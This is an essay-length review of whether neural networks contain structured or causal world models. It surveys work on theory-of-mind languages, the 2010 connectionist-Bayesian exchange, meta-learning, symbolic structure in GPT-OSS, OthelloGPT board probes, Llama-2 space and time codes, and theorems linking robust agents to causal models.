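Some of the flexibility in these experiments came from the researchers, who used their own understanding of people to write one model for dots in a maze and another for food trucks. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) argues that none of these models is itself a theory of mind, just as no single circuit diagram is the theory of electromagnetism.

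A single causal graph can't be the whole theory of how people reason about agents, because people can reason about any number of them. Theories that generate graphs, like those of Griffiths and Tenenbaum, solve that problem, but they can't represent one person reasoning about another's reasoning, as in "Alice thinks Bob thinks". General probabilistic programming languages such as Church can represent this, but they can also express programs that make no sense as descriptions of people.

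Chandra and colleagues propose that a theory of mind is a specialised programming language. Their example is memo, which they first designed for cognitive scientists. Its basic commands include "thinks", "wants", "knows" and "chooses", and a programmer can nest one agent's thoughts inside another's. Facts about walls or the rules of a game come from outside the language, since they aren't knowledge about minds.

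In one of their examples, Zoe wants to meet Ali after work but doesn't know which bar he will choose. Suppose there are two bars, and Ali goes to Tony's Tavern with probability 0.7. If meeting him is worth 10 to Zoe, the tavern is worth 7 to her on average and the other bar 3. Under the usual rule, which makes the probability of each choice proportional to the exponential of its average value, she goes to the tavern 98 per cent of the time and they meet about 69 per cent of the time.

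In a general language, it is easy to write a model in which someone acts on information they don't have. A natural-looking program in WebPPL, another language for probabilistic programs, rewards Zoe whenever her bar matches Ali's. The program then predicts that they will almost certainly meet, as if Zoe could read his mind. A program with the same mistake won't run in memo, because Zoe can't base her choice on something she doesn't know. Chandra and colleagues argue that these restrictions are what make memo a theory of mind. A general language can express everything that memo can, but it also allows programs in which Zoe reads Ali's mind.

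Worked examples support the proposal, but they don't show that people have such a language in their heads. The proposal does offer a precise way to describe how theories of mind differ. A three-year-old who can't yet understand false beliefs might have a more limited language than an adult, and growing up would then mean changing the language itself.

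## The view that networks can approximate structured models

A child who reasons about other people's beliefs might have a small programming language in her head, or she might only behave as if she had one. Connectionists, who explain thought by the combined activity of many simple, neuron-like units, prefer the second explanation. In *Letting structure emerge*, McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010) compare the mind to an anthill, which has elaborate passages that no ant planned. Ants carry grains of dirt outside when certain gases build up in the nest, and the passages are a by-product. On this view, grammars, taxonomies and causal graphs describe thought roughly as a floor plan describes an anthill. They are "occasionally useful but often misleading", and the processes that produce thought don't use them.

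### The exchange of 2010

One of their examples is a mistake that infants make at eight to ten months. An experimenter hides a toy under the same lid several times, and the infant finds it each time. Then the experimenter hides it under a second lid while the infant watches, and the infant reaches for the first lid. The traditional explanation is that infants of this age don't yet believe that objects exist independently of their own actions.

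McClelland and colleagues favour a model of reaching in which the memory of earlier reaches competes with the sight of the toy going under the new lid. The model correctly predicted that infants would sometimes make the same mistake when there was no toy at all, and that the mistake would disappear if a change of posture made the new reach a very different movement from the old one. A missing belief about objects explains neither result. The mistake is therefore poor evidence about what infants believe, but this does not show that they have no beliefs about objects.

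Their other main example is a network that learns facts about plants and animals. Given "canary" and "can", it learns to activate "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". It isn't given a taxonomy, but its internal patterns come to separate plants from animals, and later different kinds of animal. If dogs are common in its training, it goes through a stage of calling a goat "dog". Kemp and Tenenbaum's program, by contrast, had to choose one form of structure for animals, and chose a tree. A tree can't easily represent the features that predatory birds, fish and mammals share with each other but not with their prey. The network can group animals partly by kind and partly by whether they are predators.

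Supporters of the strong view replied in the same issue of the journal. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic models of cognition*, pointed out that a Bayesian model of a problem doesn't require anyone to store a list of hypotheses or apply Bayes' rule. An ordinary neural network illustrates this. If its possible settings of weights *w* are the hypotheses and *d* is the training data, Bayes' rule gives

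−log P(w | d) = −log P(d | w) − log P(w) + a constant

The first term on the right is the network's error on the data, and the second can be a penalty for large weights. A learning rule that reduces their sum is searching for the most probable weights, though no part of the network calculates such a probability.

Both sides accepted that probability matters and that neurons carry out the mind's computations. They disagreed about where to start in explaining the mind and about what networks could do. The Bayesians said a child who thinks dolphins are fish can rearrange her categories after hearing one sentence, which a network can't easily do. The connectionists replied that people memorise such a fact quickly but take years to reorganise their concepts. The Bayesians also thought it risky to start from the mechanism, because the networks of the time were far simpler than real brains and hard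 to interpret.

McClelland and colleagues' more damaging complaint about Marr's levels was that supporters of a Bayesian model can credit the model when people's answers fit it and blame the algorithm when they don't. In one experiment, people with time to think drew the correct causal conclusions from a set of events, but when they had to respond very quickly to events with the same statistics, they seemed to learn by strengthening and weakening associations. The ideal solution was the same in both cases, so a theory of the ideal solution can't explain the difference. Griffiths and colleagues answered that such differences don't contradict their approach. That is true, but the connectionists were objecting that the approach is compatible with either result.

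### What *Whither symbols* gives up

In 2010 the best argument for structured representations was that networks without them couldn't do what people do easily. By 2025 that had become hard to maintain. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, which uses Marr's levels to divide the work between symbols and networks, has five authors, including Thomas Griffiths, who led the 2010 reply, and Brenden Lake, who helped build Bayesian Program Learning.

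Griffiths and colleagues examine three abilities that had been taken as evidence that the mind uses symbols. The first is compositionality. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". Symbolic systems guarantee this ability and neural networks don't, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks were poor models of the mind. Large language models now combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in their training. For example, they can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many prime numbers.

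Productivity is the ability to produce and understand new structures. About 67 per cent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a syntactic structure that matched no sentence in its training data. Language models can also learn a new task from a few examples in their input, without any change to their weights. This resembles the quick learning that used to require a strong built-in bias.

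The paper abandons the inference from these abilities to symbolic processes in the mind. If a network without explicit symbols also has these abilities, finding them in people doesn't show that people think in symbols. The paper still uses symbolic systems to describe the problems that minds solve, and doesn't deny that minds contain symbols. It calls for new evidence, either from tasks that better distinguish symbolic from non-symbolic processes or from the networks' internal workings.

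It also acknowledges several gaps between networks and people. A misspelling or a change in capitalisation can alter a language model's behaviour in ways that make no sense. Children learn a language from perhaps 10 to 100 million words, while large models train on trillions, and models trained on only as many words as a child are much less impressive.

How much this changes someone's view depends on what they believed before. The 2010 reply already said that the mind might carry out Bayesian inference implicitly, so anyone who took Bayesian Program Learning as a description of the problem of learning letters has little to revise. But the same reply called highly structured representations "arguably necessary" for explaining many human abilities, and people who concluded from this that we literally write programs in our heads have lost their main argument.

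The three abilities are also only part of the strong view, because none is specifically causal. A system could produce endless new, grammatical sentences about barometers and still predict a storm whenever somebody pushes the needle down. *Whither symbols* removes an old reason for thinking that networks couldn't contain a structured causal model, but it doesn't show that any network contains one.

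### Practising how to learn

Much of the paper's evidence comes from meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small learning tasks instead of one large one. Suppose that in each task the network sees a few pictures that belong to a category and a few that don't, then has to classify new pictures. If the category always depends on shape, the network will learn to rely on shape in tasks it hasn't seen. Training on categories that depend on colour will produce a colour bias instead, and the designers don't have to build in either bias.

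Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used this method to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. They taught 25 adults a small artificial language whose instructions stand for rows of coloured circles. "Dax" means a red circle and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeats whatever comes before it three times, so "dax fep" is three red circles. "Kiki" swaps the order of what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, then red. Someone who has learned these rules can interpret "dax fep kiki lug" as one blue circle followed by three red ones. The adults saw 14 examples, then had to interpret ten new instructions.

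The network was a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, with about 1.4 million weights. It was trained on 100,000 tasks of this kind, each with its own randomly generated grammar. During the test, its weights were frozen, and it received the same 14 examples as part of its input.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
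| Errors that gave each word exactly one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The similarity in the first row is less remarkable than it looks, because Lake and Baroni mixed wrong answers into the training, of the kinds that people give and about as often as people give them. When the network gave its single best answer to each question, the most systematic of its ten training runs got everything right. The network predicted people's individual answers well, scoring −358 on a scale where closer to zero is better, but a symbolic model that knew the right grammar and sometimes made the same kinds of mistake scored −357. So this experiment shows that a network can behave like a person who has learned rules, but it gives no reason to prefer the network to the rules as an account of what people do.

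In a second task, 29 people guessed the meanings of instructions without seeing any examples. The network did clearly better than the symbolic model, scoring −693 against −1,009. But the network had trained on other participants' guesses, while the symbolic model had only three biases that the researchers had specified.

Practice greatly affects how well a network can use new words. In a standard test, a network sees one example of "jump" and then has to follow instructions such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". An ordinary transformer got 99 per cent of these wrong, while one that had practised with changing word meanings got 0.2 per cent wrong. But the second network always failed when the test required longer sequences of actions than it had practised, and it always failed on three kinds of new sentence structure in another test. Lake and Baroni conclude that this kind of practice,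 called meta-learning, works when a new task resembles the practised ones, but won't by itself enable a network to handle tasks that don't.

### A prior in the starting weights

If the practice tasks determine the bias, a researcher can choose the bias by choosing the tasks. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, took their tasks from a Bayesian model. The model generates formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". It gives higher prior probability to languages with shorter definitions.

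Their network learns its starting weights. In each round, the procedure samples one language, copies the network, and trains the copy on some strings from that language. It then tests the copy on other strings and adjusts the weights of the original so that a copy trained in the same way would have done better. If the copy takes only one training step, the adjustment reduces

L_test(θ − α∇L_train(θ))

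Here θ is the starting weights, L is the error on each set of strings, and α∇L_train(θ) is the change that training makes. Starting weights are good if a little training from them leads to the right language.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the network with learned starting weights on 56 languages it hadn't been trained on. To reach a given score, an ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner designed for such languages. The network with learned starting weights needed about as many as the Bayesian learner. It learned each language in at most two and a half minutes, while the Bayesian learner took between a minute and a week. It could also train on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children, far more than the Bayesian learner could handle, and it handled some features of English better than an ordinary network did.

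This looked like the best case for the view that networks can approximate structured models, because it compared a particular structured learner with a network built to imitate it. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, August 2026) found that the two were less alike than their scores. The scores cover only the 25 most frequent strings in a language, so Well and colleagues tested the network on strings of every length from a language in which each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs.

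After training on 1,000 strings, the longest of which had 16 As, the network had a perfect score. It correctly predicted the end of strings with up to 38 As, but for longer strings it always predicted the end too soon. The Bayesian learner had found the rule and would be right at any length. Only about one in five million strings in the language has more than 38 As, so the usual score could not reveal the difference. Training on a hundred times more data raised the network's limit only to 45 As.

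Thirty-eight is more than twice the longest example, so the network had done more than memorise. It had learned something that works like counting over a certain range and then becomes inaccurate. Griffiths and colleagues argue that limited memory may explain some of these failures, as it does when people lose count. But if so, more data should have made little difference to the Bayesian comparison. The network also lacks the rule itself, which a person can state even after losing count.

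Well and colleagues also deny that the method gives the network a prior. A prior is a distribution over hypotheses that constrains learning however long training lasts, whereas the starting weights are a single point that the network moves away from as it trains. When they trained the network for longer than McCoy and Griffiths had, its predictions for new strings got worse. Favourable starting weights are still an inductive bias, but a weaker and more fragile one than the Bayesian model's.

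### Symbols inside the vectors

Scores like these aren't enough to determine what a system contains. LeGris and colleagues had found the same problem with edited programs, which reproduced the mistakes of neural networks about as well as those of people. The remaining option is to examine the system's internal workings.

A network represents its input as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Adding up one vector for each word would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same total, so a network that tells them apart must also represent which word is where. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed a way to do this. Each word, or filler, has a vector *f*, and each position, or role, has a vector *r*. The whole sentence is then

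W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which ties "cats" to "subject". The sum runs over all the words, and W and b stretch and shift the result, so the structure may not be visible in the numbers.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary networks learn this scheme without being designed to. They fitted the formula to the vectors inside GPT-OSS, an OpenAI language model with public weights, while it did six tasks covering arithmetic, logic, coding and grammar. Then they replaced the model's vectors for the varying part of its input with those the formula produced. The model's accuracy on the six tasks fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on average.

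They could also edit one part of a sentence. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the vector for "polite" describing the subject. GPT-OSS then behaved as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the intended change occurred 90 per cent of the time. These edits show that the model uses the information, which probes, such as the ones that read positions on a game board, can't show because they only detect that it is present.

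A sceptic might suspect that the network simply has a separate code for every word in every position. To check, the researchers left some combinations out when they fitted the formula. It still worked well on most of the combinations it had missed, which it could do only if the network combines words and positions in a regular way. (Arithmetic in GPT-OSS was an exception.)

These results complicate the argument of *Whither symbols*, which McCoy also co-wrote. *Whither symbols* treats networks as having the abilities without the symbols. If McCoy and colleagues are right, the networks may have the abilities partly because they have developed something close to symbols. They don't conclude that a network is just a symbolic system, because the fit is good but imperfect. For example, they trained a second network to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's vector for the full stop at the end. It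 succeeded 71 per cent of the time with the real vectors and 96 per cent with the formula's tidier versions, although it had never seen those in training.

This evidence is limited because the researchers had to propose the roles themselves, the sentences followed fixed patterns, and the roles were positions in a sentence, a list or a sum, not causes and effects. Structured representations also don't guarantee structured behaviour. Networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appears only as the subject often make errors when it appears as the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop structured representations only for combinations that appeared in its training data. If so, inferring what a network can do from its representations is as unsafe as the reverse inference.

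### Where the structure came from

All of these networks learned from material that already had the structure, so they may have only copied what symbolic minds put there. People wrote the text and the code, and researchers generated the artificial grammars by rule.

Griffiths and colleagues accept the premise and use it as a reason to keep symbols in descriptions of the problem. I think the objection has little force on the question of what a trained network contains, because a copy can do what the original does. It has much more force against the claim that networks explain how people come to think as they do. No child practises 100,000 artificial grammars, and Lake and Baroni say their procedure isn't a realistic account of development. McCoy and Griffiths call meta-learning a tool for giving a network a chosen bias, and the bias they chose came from a symbolic model.

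Video is a better test because the events it shows, such as a ball rolling, are not composed of symbols. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) studies V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns from ordinary videos by predicting its own abstract representation of hidden parts, rather than their pixels. The researchers borrowed a method from studies of infants, who tend to look longer at impossible events. They showed the network pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, such as one where an object vanishes behind a screen, and checked which produced the larger prediction error.

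V-JEPA picked out the physically impossible video 98 per cent of the time on one set of tests but only 62 per cent on another, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A version trained on just a week of video still did better than chance. Networks that predict pixels, and language models that accept video, scored much closer to chance. The result counts against the claim that a learner must start with built-in knowledge of objects. Because V-JEPA learned from video, the structure it learned can't have come from the grammar of a human language.

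This success is weaker evidence for anything like the physics engine that Battaglia and colleagues proposed. A network can detect that a ball's disappearance is unexpected without being able to compute where the ball would have gone if something had knocked it sideways. The success also depended on fairly simple scenes. Later in 2025, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues published *IntPhys 2*, a harder set of films with more complex and varied scenes. People were almost always right about which events were possible, but most of the networks tested did no better than chance.

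## The view that representing the state of the world is enough

V-JEPA's errors on impossible videos don't show whether its activity represents where a hidden ball is. Li and colleagues, whose review of the term "world model" introduced this subject, hold that a network has a world model if its activity represents the state of the world in the right way. Their 2025 paper turns that idea into a testable definition.

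### The definition

Their example is a neural network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a real living room with the robot somewhere in it. A camera turns the state of the room into an image, and this step is the observation function α. The image is the network's input X, and the signals the network sends to the motors are its output Y. The internal activations Z are the activity levels of the network's units partway through the calculation, so the calculation has two parts, f₁ from X to Z and f₂ from Z to Y.

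The proposed world model M is the robot's position on a floor plan, and there are two routes to it. Someone could look at the room and mark the robot's position on the plan, which is the function φ₁ from W to M. Or someone could ignore the room and calculate the position from the network's activations, using a function g from Z to M. The network contains a world model if both routes lead to the same point for every state *w* of the room:

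φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Few networks are exact, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation.

Both φ₁ and g have to be simple, because otherwise almost any network would pass. A sufficiently complicated g could compute the robot's position directly from the camera image, or from the activations of a network with random weights, so finding one would show only that the image contained the information. If φ₁ could be anything, a researcher could choose any g and call its output a model of something in the room. In practice, g is usually a weighted sum of the activations, the activity of one unit, or a very small neural network. When the world has no exact mathematical description, φ₁ can be a description or label that a person could easily give.

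The "sentiment neuron" is a real example. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and found one unit whose activity tracked how positive a review was. Using that unit alone, they could classify film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.9 per cent using all 4,096 units. Here W includes the reviewers and their feelings, X is the text, and M is the writer's sentiment. A human reader supplies φ₁, and g reads off the one unit.

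### Ruling out trivial cases

The definition still includes uninteresting cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions. A world model is *learned* only if no comparably simple function could read it directly from the input. Suppose the camera hung from the ceiling and the robot was a bright dot on a dark floor. A weighted sum of the pixels would give the robot's position, so finding that position in the network's activations would not show that the network had learned a world model.

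Data can contain more information about the state of the world than it appears to. Networks that turn words into vectors put countries and their capitals in a consistent relation to each other, but counts of which words occur together already have roughly that structure. A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens shows that, for a system whose state has *n* numbers, 2*n* + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are normally enough to reconstruct the state, up to a smooth distortion. The state of a swinging pendulum consists of two numbers, its angle and its speed, so five readings of the angle alone would normally be enough. A network could therefore contain the pendulum's whole state merely because it had kept the last five readings.

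A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output either. If researchers train a network to report the robot's position, they shouldn't be surprised to find the position in its activations. (Other researchers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a different idea.)

Even a learned and emergent model might do nothing. The robot's position could be in one group of units while the motors depended entirely on another. A world model is *causal* if it determines some aspect A of the output, such as whether the robot turns left or right. If h picks out that aspect and φ₂ is the rule that leads from M to A, then for activations *z*

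h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

On ordinary inputs, this equation could hold by coincidence. The robot might always turn left near the window because of the light there, and its position would then predict its turns without affecting them. Li and colleagues therefore suggest testing the equation on activations that no input produces. Researchers can do this by editing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Radford and colleagues held the sentiment unit at 1 or −1 while their network generated reviews. The reviews were positive or negative to match, although some of the negative ones included a positive sentence.

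A *causally complete* model alone determines the whole output. The sentiment neuron fails this condition because knowing that a review is favourable isn't enough to determine its next letter. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete world model in ChatGPT, though networks trained on small mathematical tasks may have one.

The last term, *local*, relaxes the definition, because a local world model has to hold only for some states of the world. In a 2021 study, for example, a language model read descriptions of actions in a small imaginary setting, and its activations represented the results of those actions. There was no evidence that these representations helped explain its behaviour on other topics. Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems have only local models.

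### Two meanings of "causal"

In this definition, "causal" means that a representation affects the network's output. In the strong view, a causal model represents what causes what in the world. A network could have a representation that affects its output without having a causal model in this strong sense.

A network might forecast storms from photographs of a barometer and have a unit that tracks the needle. If changing that unit's activity changes the forecast, the unit is causal in the sense that Li and colleagues use. But the network would also forecast a storm if somebody pushed the needle down by hand, so it would have no causal model of the weather. Changing the unit is an intervention on the network, while the strong view requires the network to represent the effects of an intervention on the barometer.

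### An Othello board in the activations

The best-studied case is a network that learned the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the player then flips the trapped discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move from a list of the squares played so far, such as "D3, E3". It was given no board, no rules and no information about which squares are neighbours.

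In new games, the network's top choice of move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers trained a network without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Occupied squares are easy to identify from the moves, since discs never leave the board, but a disc may have changed colour several times. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums, misclassified 20.4 per cent of squares at best, not much better than the 26.7 per cent they misclassified on a network with random weights. Probes that were small neural networks misclassified only 1.7 per cent, compared with 25.4 per cent when the network being probed had random weights.

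*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the second kind of probe might have computed the board instead of finding it in the activations. The comparison with random weights shows that the probe couldn't compute the board from just any activations. But training might have arranged the information about the moves so that the probe could finish the computation.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this worry by changing the labels. Its linear probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and the best probes classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. The earlier linear probes for colour had failed because a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's, and a weighted sum can't express a rule of that form. The same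 network seemed to lack a simple code for the board until someone guessed the right M.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares linear probes with a predictor that uses which player placed each disc but never turns any over. With the labels "black" and "white", the predictor was right on 80 per cent of squares and the linear probe on only 74 per cent, so the probe's score is no evidence that the network works out which discs change colour. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the predictor scored 81 per cent and the linear probe 99 per cent. This comparison is close to a test of the "learned" condition, and the board code passes it.

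The code also affects the network's predictions. Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited the activations until their probe's output changed for one square, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Measured against the same altered boards, its predictions before the edit averaged 2.68 errors. The edits worked at least as well on boards that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors, so the network can't have been relying on similar games from its training. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors just by adding a vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

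Later studies support the main finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Llama-2, on Othello and concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board, with very similar features. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports that the representation of the board combines separate vectors for squares and colours in the way Smolensky proposed for words and their positions.

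According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), even a one-layer network linearly encodes the board, but only deeper networks use this encoding to choose moves.

### Rules of thumb

Other information besides the board code also affects the predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that from about halfway through a game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may use simpler cues, such as whether discs surround the square. But editing the board code in these positions still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network probably uses both the board code and simpler cues.

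The network also seems to work out the board partly by rules of thumb. It has only eight layers for a game of up to 60 moves, so it can't update the board one move at a time, as a person would. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a unit from an earlier study that becomes active when a player has just taken A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The unit shifts the board code towards giving B4, C4 and D4 to that player. This will often be right, but the rule doesn't depend on whose discs were there before, so other units must sometimes correct it.

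Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. In one layer, short rules about the board described 913 of the 2,048 units well. They then switched off the units that responded to a particular pattern of discs that made a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell to under 1 per cent of its former value in 7.7 per cent of cases when that pattern made it legal, and in 0.8 per cent when a different pattern did. The units evidently do something close to what the rules describe, but in most cases the move still had some probability without them. Some of the remaining mechanisms may be more general. Singh and colleagues mention circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, which Maar described in a 2025 post, *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model*.

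Li and colleagues accept that the Othello network relies on brittle heuristics as well as its internal representation of the board. They say that in such cases the world model explains only part of the system's behaviour. This is consistent with their definition, which doesn't cover how a network arrives at its model. But the heuristics matter to anyone who wants to rely on the network in unusual games. The edits to impossible boards tested only how the network gets from the board to the legal moves, and heuristics are also involved in working out the board from the moves played. Good behaviour isn't guaranteed either. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) found that a network trained on real games usually failed to treat different openings as equivalent when they led to the same board.

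### Places and dates in a language model

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked in Llama-2 for a map of the real world, which is larger and less exact than an Othello board. They gave Llama-2 the names of nearly 40,000 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's activations. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for.

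| What the probe read from the largest Llama-2 | R² |
|---|---|
| Location of places around the world | 0.91 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.36 |
| Year in which a historical figure died | 0.84 |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 0.89 |
| Date of a news headline | 0.75 |

The probe, rather than the network, might have supplied the geography. If the network represented only which country each place was in, a linear probe could learn coordinates for each country and produce something like a map. So Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without places from one country, then tested them on that country. On average, the probes put 16 per cent of other places closer to a test place's true location than they put the test place itself. The figure was 7 per cent when the training included the country, and guessing would give 50 per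 cent. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction but not the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network represents location, and say it doesn't fully rule out a code made of many overlapping regions.

Place names also contain clues. Garg found that combinations of two to four letters predict location with an R² of 0.61 for the world and 0.33 for New York City. The probes do much better than this for the world, but not clearly better for New York. Garg's comparison covers only spelling. Li and colleagues are concerned that counts of which words occur together already contain rough geography, and they say more work is needed to establish that the map is a learned world model.

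Some evidence suggests that Llama-2 uses its code for dates. In the smallest version, Gurnee and Tegmark set the activity of one unit that tracked release dates to different values while the network completed statements that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". Different values produced different decades. Switching off a unit that tracked location made the network worse at predicting words in passages about climate. These are effects of single units on a few kinds of text, so they are much weaker evidence than a thousand edited Othello boards. Gurnee and Tegmark say that codes for space and time aren't in themselves "a dynamic causal world model", though they suspect that such a model might be built on them.

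### Why the definition is minimal

Li and colleagues had seen heated arguments in which it wasn't clear what people were disagreeing about. They wanted experiments to be able to settle whether a term applies, and they think asking whether a network "understands" its input only adds confusion. They kept the definition minimal to include models much weaker than those of cognitive science, because they found these weaker models interesting too.

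Li and colleagues look inside the network because good performance can have uninteresting causes. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses without error from a stored table of move sequences, but they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. They also point out that people who argue about world models often want to know whether a system's success will carry over to new situations, which its score on familiar ones doesn't show.

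The computer scientist Jacob Andreas has proposed a scale of models, which Melanie Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* with the example of the solar system. A look-up table holds fixed answers to fixed questions. A map can show which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show both. Only a simulator can work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Li and colleagues place their definition at the level of the map.

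### What it leaves out

The strong view requires much more than a map. M could be a set of probabilities for where the robot is, but a single position also meets the definition. M doesn't have to generate data or represent causes. Both causal models of the barometer include the air pressure, so a network that represented the pressure could meet the definition even if its predictions followed the backwards model.

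Li and colleagues discuss the omission of actions more than any other. They leave simulation for later work, and say that a definition covering states, actions and the results of actions would be an important extension. If someone adds a move to the Othello network's input and runs it again, a probe can recover the new board, so the network does compute what a move does to the discs. But it does this only after the move has been entered as one already played. None of these experiments shows the network trying out several moves and comparing the results, which is what Craik thought a small-scale model was for.

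The definition doesn't require compositionality either. The Othello code appears to have reusable parts, but a network with an unrelated vector for every combination of square and colour would also satisfy the definition. Nor does the definition require that a network can use its representation for new goals. A player trying to win, or to lose as quickly as possible, would need exactly the information in the board code, but the network learned only to predict random legal moves, and its training didn't favour one legal move over another.

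The word "learned" is also misleading, because it means only that the input didn't already contain the model in a simple form. The Othello network trained on 20 million games, and the definition sets no limit on the number. The definition also doesn't require a network to have general knowledge that would help it with a different game, or to revise its model when the rules change.

This definition is stricter than the strong view in one respect, though, because the strong view doesn't specify how a mind has to store its model. If Tenenbaum is right that people build small causal models only when they need them, someone could have a world model in the strong sense but fail the weak definition's test much of the time.

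## The view that reliable behaviour reveals a model

Behaviour can reveal a model that a search through activations might miss. If a ship's captain makes sensible decisions no matter how the weather and the instruments change, she must know something about how they work, even if we can't tell where in her brain that knowledge is stored. Some researchers have proved theorems, based on this intuition, about what a reliable agent must know. Others have built tests that look for gaps in what an apparently capable system has learned.

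### Adapting to changes

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that sees some facts about its surroundings, makes a decision and gets a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Somebody then intervenes on the world, for example by fixing a variable at one value, shifting all its values by the same amount, or choosing between such changes at random. The agent knows what the change was, or the odds of each possible change, but can't practise under the new conditions.

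If the agent makes the best decision after every change of this kind, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph of the variables that affect its payoff, with all the probabilities. The graph includes variables that the agent never sees.

The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the rest of the world and that no single decision is best in all conditions. Reconstructing the graph also requires knowing the payoffs and what the variables are. The result doesn't cover some rare, finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects how much the payoff varies but never its average.

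The barometer shows how the reconstruction works. Suppose the captain earns 1 point if she sails in calm weather, loses 1 if she sails into a storm, and gets nothing if she stays in port. She should sail whenever the chance of a storm is below one half. If somebody forces the needle to "low", that chance is 0.24, so she should sail. Now imagine a more powerful meddler who forces the needle down and also conjures up a storm. The captain knows that the ordinary meddler was at work with probability *q* and the powerful one otherwise. The needle points to "low" in both cases, and the chance of a storm is

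0.24*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 0.76*q*

This equals one half when *q* is about 0.66. An observer who doesn't know the 0.24 can vary *q*, note where the captain changes her decision, and calculate it as 1 − 0.5/0.66, which is about 0.24. A captain who believed that the needle drives the pressure would put the chance of a storm at 0.58 even with the ordinary meddler, so she would never sail. The captain's decisions therefore reveal which causal model she is acting on. Repeating the procedure for other variables recovers the rest of the graph.

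Real agents make mistakes, so suppose the captain's decisions can score up to 0.1 points less on average than the best ones, a shortfall known as regret. She might then change her decision anywhere between *q* = 0.59 and *q* = 0.72, and the observer would put the chance of a storm between 0.16 and 0.31. That range is wide, but it still rules out 0.58. Richens and Everitt prove that when regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it, though weak causal links may go undetected. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for nearly optimal decisions after such changes.

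This goes well beyond the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything that can control a system must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem shows only that some best controller acts as a fixed function of the system's state, and that a controller that always does the same thing meets that description.

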